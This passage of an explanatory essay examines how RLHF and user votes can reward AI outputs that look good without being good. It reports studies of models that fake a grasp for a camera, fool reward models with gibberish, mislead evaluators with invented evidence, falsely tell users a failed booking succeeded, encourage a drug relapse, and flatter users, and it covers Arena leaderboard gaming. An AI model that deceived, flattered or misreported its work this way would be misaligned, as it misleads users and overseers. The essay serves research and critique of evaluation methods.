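| What matters to the judge | Visible in the picture | Often hidden, as with the truth of an answer |

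In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions. An output that scores well for a bad reason can therefore shape the system even if no one has looked at it. On Picbreeder, a poor image could become a parent only if someone chose it.

The number of selections matters because repeated selection magnifies small biases. On Picbreeder, every generation required a click from a user, and users stopped when they lost interest. A reward model can keep selecting without a person present. The backflipping robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, while its human judge worked for less than one hour.

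Picbreeder's users could also branch away from any one person's odd taste. RLHF usually combines many raters' choices in one reward model and uses it to train one system, so a weakness the raters share can affect everyone who uses that system.

Whether the person judging can see what matters probably makes the biggest difference. Someone who asks whether a medicine is safe can see the answer's wording, length and confidence, but may be unable to check whether it is true.

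### The hand in front of the camera

In an early example of a fooled human judge, from the same 2017 work, OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it held its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The evaluators saw a flat video and could not judge the depth. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to estimate.

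This is a simple case of gaming the selector. The evaluators wanted a grasp but rewarded behavior that only looked like one. The fix gave the same evaluators a better view, so they could tell a real grasp from an apparent one. OpenAI does not report how often the trick succeeded, so the case shows that evaluators can be fooled but not how common this is.

### Fooling the reward model or the person

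A reward model can also give a high score because of an error that no person would make. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to find such errors in the top-ranked model on a public test of reward models. A fixed code scrambled the language model's output into meaningless text, the reward model scored that text, and reinforcement learning raised the score.

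On 100 prompts, reference answers from GPT-5 scored 17.48 on average. Gibberish from the two versions of the code averaged 33.64 and 43.78, and outscored the reference answer to the same prompt in 97.6% and 100% of cases, respectively. Random text averaged −3.42, so text did not score highly just for being strange. The search had found patterns that exploited the model, much as evolution found images that fooled classifiers in 2015.

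These attacks ran without any penalty for drifting, and the code pushed the text outside normal language, so ordinary RLHF is unlikely to produce such text. If it did, anyone who read the output would notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that fooling a person is harder than fooling a reward model, because training works only against the reward model and the trick has to carry over to the person. It also argues that fooling a person is more harmful, because the person who would have rejected the output no longer does.

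Excessive length lies somewhere between the two, because a reward model may overrate it but a busy reader may also mistake it for thoroughness. Zhang and colleagues cite three studies in which reward models favoured overly long answers regardless of quality. Wen and colleagues describe a model whose answers became longer and worse when it was trained on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

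### Wrong answers that people accepted

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot by having people judge answers the model gave before and after the training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators in both tasks didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer, and they were paid more for correct judgements.

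The researchers trained the reading model with two different reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on their general votes between chatbots. The programming task had no learned reward model. Instead, a program was rewarded if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had found that people typically wrote two or three simple tests. This was a written objective that imitated a hurried judge, so strictly speaking it was not RLHF.

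| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right, rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 on programming, while the models' correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

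Wen and colleagues checked whether evaluators had tried less hard. Programming evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after the training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of evaluators got worse at judging, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less.

Training had changed the answers in ways that people's usual checks missed. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. Evaluators who read one set of made-up statistics became very confident that the answer was right. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own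 simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

Time pressure must have contributed to the rise. The average passage had about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, or perhaps 3,700 English words. Nobody can read that much carefully in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely partly on the model's argument. But they had the same limit before the RLHF training, so it cannot explain the rise alone. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so we don't know how much more time would have helped.

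### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training withheld most of the information the reading model needed to answer correctly. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding correct but could not check whether it was.

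The language model saw only the first 482 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 88.6% of those used in training and 86.4% of those set aside for validation lacked enough information to settle the question. So the model usually had to guess, and it could raise its score mainly by arguing more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter.

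They then repaired one setting, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, had the model reason before it answered, and revised the prompts. Accuracy rose above 70% during training, and there was no more hacking, which they defined as reward going up while accuracy goes down.

It is less clear which repair ended the hacking. When the researchers shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the hacking did not return. Access to the full passage therefore seems to explain most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the new prompts may have been enough to stop the hacking.

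Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, which matters because a model can become more persuasive while its accuracy stays the same. Their definition would not count that as hacking, but it could still raise the false positive rate. They also did not fix the other two settings. In the programming task, training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

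In a reply published with the re-analysis, the original team said that popular training software often shortens inputs. They had hidden the passage from the reward model to imitate judges who have no time to check a long text. The flaws in the reward were part of the design, but nobody had prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, so they still considered the deception unintended.

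The reply is partly reasonable, since many real judges are in a hurry. But the study's evaluators could consult the passage, whereas the reward model had nothing to consult, and the original paper did not mention this difference. The experiment is still useful evidence that training against a judge that cannot check the facts can produce arguments that also persuade people who can check some of them. It provides little evidence about how often this happens when the training includes the relevant information.

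### Annotators and users

Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but they distinguish between paid annotators, whose feedback Wen's experiment imitated, and users. They attribute misleading behaviour in released products to training on users' feedback. (In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had become too flattering.) Annotators follow instructions and usually have no stake in the answer, whereas users ask about their own lives, may hope for a particular reply, and often rate it before they know how things turn out.

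Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give negative feedback if the model mentioned it. After training, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of travelling. The robot hand case was similar, because the camera hid the failed grasp.

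In another setting, users told the model about harmful desires, such as going back to a drug. Some gave positive feedback when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage them and behaved properly with everyone else. Such models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxicity than before the training.

All the users were simulated, though, and the researchers gave the model background descriptions that made the vulnerable ones seem gullible or dependent. Real users will not always give such clear clues. The experiment shows that rewards from a small group can lead a model to behave in ways aimed at that group, but it does not show how many real people would reward such behaviour.

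Delaying the rating is one possible remedy. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping assistants on preferences from a language model that played the customer. One learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer had seen whether the purchase met their needs. The researchers call the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

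They then had 200 people shop with one of the assistants. Each person rated it on a five-point scale before and after learning whether the product met their requirements. Utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that failed the requirements, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with the cheapest suitable product scoring highest.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
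|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a developer who stopped there would have seen no reason to prefer either assistant. Once the same people knew the outcome, they could easily tell the assistants apart. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that the timing of a judgement can matter as much as the judge's ability. It also gives some support to judging a hearing aid after a day's wear instead of after a short trial. The outcome of a purchase can be clear within minutes, but career or medical advice may take years to prove right or wrong.

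In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same group examined the claims made by the assistant trained on immediate ratings, controlling what information it had about a feature that a customer wanted. When it had no information, it claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the product lacked the feature, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Separate multiple-choice questions suggested that the assistant had not become confused about the facts, but its claims had come to depend less on them. The preferences again came from a simulated customer, so the results show what rewarding satisfaction can do, not what a typical group of human raters would produce.

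Annotators' ratings can also be unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of human ratings, identical content received ratings across the whole scale. Some people may have had no real preference between routine replies and picked a number anyway. If such errors are random, more ratings will average them out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that time on task, breaks and workload shift people's choices in a consistent direction, which more ratings would not correct. Researchers usually cannot check this because the available datasets typically contain only the prompt, the replies and the choice. Research on interactive evolution has the same gap, and recording when each rater started and took breaks would be an easy first step towards filling it.

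### Flattery

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

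They then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and rarer on the others. Stronger selection can therefore reduce flattery as well as increase it.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that flattery will be worse when people rate replies to their own questions, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief may prefer a reply that repeats it. They did not test this. A direct test would have half the raters judge replies to their own questions and half judge replies to other people's.

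Human preferences are only one source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families, ranging from base models, which have learned only to predict text, to released products. Every base model already moved towards an answer suggested by someone in the prompt, and moved further when that person was a professor than when they were an unreliable stranger.

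Backing down in conversation mostly appeared after pretraining. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while the released models gave up more than half of the answers they had held least firmly. This tendency to back down began during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, before any training on preferences. Preference training then reduced it in one model family and increased it further in another. RLHF therefore does not account for all flattery, at least in models of this size (about 7 to 8 billion parameters) on multiple-choice questions.

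Several recent experiments measured whether people reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering replies 9% higher in quality than replies without flattery, in both a hypothetical and a live experiment. They also placed more trust in the flattering model's competence and morality.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a study in which 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. The flattering assistant won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who picked it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who saw only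 the choices could not tell whether these people wanted pleasant company, in which case they chose well, or wanted good advice and chose the assistant because it was pleasant, which would be gaming.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that extra flattery may add little. They gave one model four sets of instructions, ranging from putting accuracy first to agreeing at almost any cost, and left one version unchanged. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions with one version, and another 198 each used one to improve their emails.

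| | Accuracy first | No special instructions | Strong flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user's stated view | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy when a user kept objecting | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |

Participants rated the accurate version significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The flattering versions did no better than the ordinary one. People may dislike contradiction more than they enjoy extra praise, or the ordinary model may already have been agreeable enough. Either way, training on such ratings would push a model away from the most accurate version but give little extra reward for being the most flattering.

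However, these participants did not choose falsehood over truth. The accuracy figures come from a separate test with simulated objections, and the policy questions had no single right answer. In the email task, the accurate assistant was less popular, but an AI grader that did not know which version had helped found no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts.

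## Chatbots and leaderboards shaped by users' votes

Chatbot developers use millions of ordinary people as selectors. A thumbs-up under an answer can become training data, and votes on a public website can influence which version of a model a company releases. Two disputes in April 2025 involved such votes. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users, and Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model on a popular leaderboard after customising it to suit voters.

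### An update that users liked in trials

OpenAI published two accounts of the withdrawal. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the sequence of events. The company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

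The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, alongside existing signals for qualities such as correctness and safety. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1 and a flattering one 0, while users' clicks give them 0.4 and 1. If clicks count for 55% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.67 to 0.55. Raising their share to 60% leaves it ahead, by 0.64 to 0.60. Raising it again to 65% puts the flattering reply ahead, by 0.65 to 0.61, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

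OpenAI has not published its real weights, or a comparison with the same update without the clicks. It called its explanation an early assessment and added that memory sometimes made the flattery worse. The case is good evidence that users' approval can push a deployed model towards flattery, but it doesn't show how much the clicks contributed.

Before the update's release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had no release test for it. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

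The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which reflect much the same approval that the training had rewarded. If people enjoy flattery enough to reward it in training, they will probably also enjoy it in a trial. The shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues trained had a similar problem, since customers rated both assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought.

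It is less clear why the problem became obvious so quickly after the release. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which suggests that users may have tired of the flattery over time. But the number of users could also explain it. If only 1% of 500 million users disliked the update, that would be five million people, enough to produce a great many complaints, whereas a small trial would include few such users. OpenAI does not say whether the share of thumbs-up clicks ever fell, so the withdrawal doesn't prove that typical users had turned against the model.

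The company judged the update by more than its popularity. Its Model Spec, a written guide to how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a definition of sycophancy in which a model exploits its evaluators' quirks to look preferable without improving, which is very close to gaming the selector. In this case, the written standard and a few experts' unease were better guides than users' votes.

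OpenAI said it would now block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good, add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes offer volunteers an early trial. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. This choice would help people whose tastes differ, much as branching did on Picbreeder, but it would not protect someone who chose the most flattering personality.

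### How votes become a ranking

The leaderboard in the Llama 4 dispute began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes because counting wins would be unfair to chatbots that had faced strong opponents. RLHF uses the same formula to score individual answers, but Arena gives each chatbot one score for all its answers. It scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

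The formula can also rank chatbots that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, it predicts that A would beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. This assumes that voters' preferences fit on a single scale. If 60% of voters always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, the scores are the same as if every voter preferred A 60% of the time.

Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of several ranking methods on Arena's votes and another dataset. The researchers built rankings from part of the data and checked them against the rest. Bradley–Terry could be accurate, but only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a method from e-sports, was usually more consistent when the numbers were uneven. Arena reweights its votes to allow for uneven sampling and now shows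 the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold. Such refinements make the ranking a better summary of the votes, but they do not improve the voters' judgments.

### Longer answers win more votes

The group that started the site looked for superficial influences on its votes. For LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), it measured four features of each answer: its length, and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For each feature it calculated

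z = (a − b)/(a + b)

where a and b are the values for the two answers. Dividing by the total means that 40 tokens against 20 counts as a big difference, but 520 against 500 hardly matters. The analysts then normalised these differences, added them to the Bradley–Terry formula and let the votes determine the weight of each.

| Feature | Weight with all four features | Weight with formatting only |
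|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

Length affected votes far more than formatting did. If each feature was normalised to standard deviations, an answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models, equivalent to about 43 leaderboard points. Lists seem to matter only when the analysis leaves out length, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more of them.

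Style affected some models' ranks considerably. Adjusting for all four style features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leading model stayed first.

But LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational. Working through a maths problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right, so the adjustment may penalise models for being thorough. It also doesn't correct for appealing features that nobody has measured, such as a confident tone. Arena now applies the adjustment by default, so its rankings depend on a written formula as well as votes, and developers have a reason to look for appealing features that the formula doesn't cover.

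A later analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also adjusted the ranking for emojis and emotional tone. Length still had a weight of 0.238, positive tones helped slightly, and the number of emojis made almost no difference. Grok-3 and the version of Llama 4 that Meta had submitted dropped in the adjusted ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

This evidence doesn't show whether voters like detailed answers or are taking a shortcut. Surge AI, which competes with Arena, argues that voters spend only seconds on an answer and cannot check facts in that time. In one example it gives, a voter preferred an answer that equated a 9-inch round cake pan with a 9 × 13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the other 117, so the answer was false. But one vote can't show how common such mistakes are, and Surge AI does not report measuring voters'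 attention.

Arena could investigate why voters favor longer answers by estimating the effect of length separately for quick and slow votes, and for a person's first and twentieth votes of the day. If the effect grew over a session even when the answers were comparable, that would suggest tiredness. A constant effect would fit a lasting taste for detail, or a habit of skimming even when fresh. The published analyses do not make these comparisons.

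Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. It compares models in the middle of people's own conversations and encourages them to continue with the winner. Voters may be less careless because they have a use for the better answer. But the leaderboard still measures which answer people prefer when they read it, even if that answer later turns out to be wrong.

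### Meta's customised model

In April 2025 Meta submitted a model to the leaderboard under the name Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. It differed from the version Meta had released for download. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the site said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and changed its rules.

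The immediate problem was labelling, because people who relied on the score could not download the model that had earned it. Meta would have avoided that complaint by releasing the customised version. But the submission also shows that a large developer found it worthwhile to tailor a model to voters. Whether this counts as gaming the selector depends on what the customisation improved. Voters may have got clearer and friendlier answers that they would want again, or merely livelier ones. We can't tell which from the score alone, but its drop after adjustment for style and tone suggests that presentation contributed.

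### Choosing the best of 27

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported on 243 models from 42 developers in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on about two million contests. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the image leaderboard. Google had tested ten on the main leaderboard over three months. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

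A developer who tests many variants and publishes the best adds a round of selection. Meta had 27 candidates, each a complete, trained chatbot, while a Picbreeder user saw 15 images at a time. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so nobody outside the companies involved knows whether Meta released the variant that voters liked best.

The researchers, many of whom work at Cohere, tried the tactic themselves with the company's models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

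Arena correctly replied that the scores of the identical copies were well within the expected statistical error. If the reported ranges are 95% intervals, the 17-point gap between them is only about 1.1 standard errors, whereas the 38-point gap between the different variants is about 2.2. But the experiment with identical copies still showed, as intended, that luck alone can move a model up the ranking.

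It is harder to say how much luck matters when there are more variants. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from ten in another. Arena objected that the original simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimated the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking as new votes arrived. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the site adds that if the variants really differ, one purpose of a benchmark is to help a developer find the best one.

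These estimates partly measure different things. A chosen variant leads partly through luck and partly because voters like it, and only the second part will persist in fresh votes. The best of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. If each measured score has a random error of 10 points, the expected gain is as follows.

| Real spread in appeal between variants (standard deviation) | Gain in the measured score | Part due to luck | Part that lasts |
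|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (identical copies) | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 points | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points | 45 | 9 | 36 |

LMArena's reply deals well with the luck, but the gain that lasts comes from appeal to voters, which may reflect both how good an answer is and how eye-catching it is. If these two qualities vary independently and contribute equally, half of the lasting gain comes from being eye-catching, and new voters with the same tastes will confirm it. LMArena calls it "a positive thing" when testing before release helps models suit millions of people's preferences, but OpenAI's flattering update also suited the preferences of its trial users.

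Willison was disappointed that the site's first response did not address the selection of variants. The site stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. This prevents the company from advertising a score for a model nobody can use, but it also hides the variants that scored lower. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time.

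The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy had been secret. More than a year earlier, LMSYS (2024) had publicly described testing unreleased models anonymously and sharing the results privately with the developer. But in its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several variants, so the old wording had evidently left that unclear. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later included the statement.

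### Learning what voters ask

Developers also learn from private tests what people ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Arena countered that open models accounted for 40.9% of contests. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and including them brings the total for open models to 38.6%.

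The data could be valuable because visitors repeat prompts. About 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To measure the advantage of having this data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small language model on different amounts of it. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, and also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

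| Share of training data from Arena | Contests won on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the model improved on Arena's prompts without improving in general. The experiment makes that plausible but does not establish it. Arena pointed out that GPT-4o, rather than people, had judged the ArenaHard answers. ArenaHard's rankings of existing models closely match the site's own, but a model trained to do well on Arena's prompts might not gain as much with human voters. MMLU is also a narrow check on a model's other abilities, because training on real conversations could make a chatbot more helpful without teaching it more facts.

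*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and says that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries. Singh and colleagues' evidence is mostly about unequal access and selective publication, which could distort a ranking even if every voter were an excellent judge. The effect of length supports the claim about persuasion more directly, but longer answers could win partly because they are better.

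### Arena in late 2026

Arena (2026) reports that its leaderboard has more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it reached annualised revenue of $100 million in June by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Sacra, an investment research firm, says that customers pay according to how much they test. Arena therefore earns more when the companies it ranks make more use of its voters.

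Developers may still test several variants in private. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the score of a model that was previously tested anonymously stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Developers who want a score before the general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. These rules address the Llama 4 dispute and the problem of lucky scores, but they let a developer keep whichever variant voters prefer.

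Arena also continues to find biases in its votes. In March 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into contests between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been using. Arena now adjusts for both. The left-hand advantage is a bias but not gaming, like the advantage of a place on Picbreeder's front page. The same-company advantage is more ambiguous, because a familiar style might sway voters, but they might also have chosen that company's model because it suited them.

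In June 2026 Arena launched a separate leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. It ranks them using people's behaviour, such as whether they download the file the agent produces, express disapproval or ask the model to try again. A download is better evidence than a glance at two answers, but Arena, like Galactic Arms Race, needs a formula to turn behaviour into a score. Its original measure of steerability counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine could therefore beat one that made a single mistake and failed to fix it, and a model that made none earned no credit. In September Arena changed the formula to reward models for getting things right the first time.

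In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as taking unauthorised actions or falsely claiming to have finished a task. People voting on an agent's final message could easily miss both.
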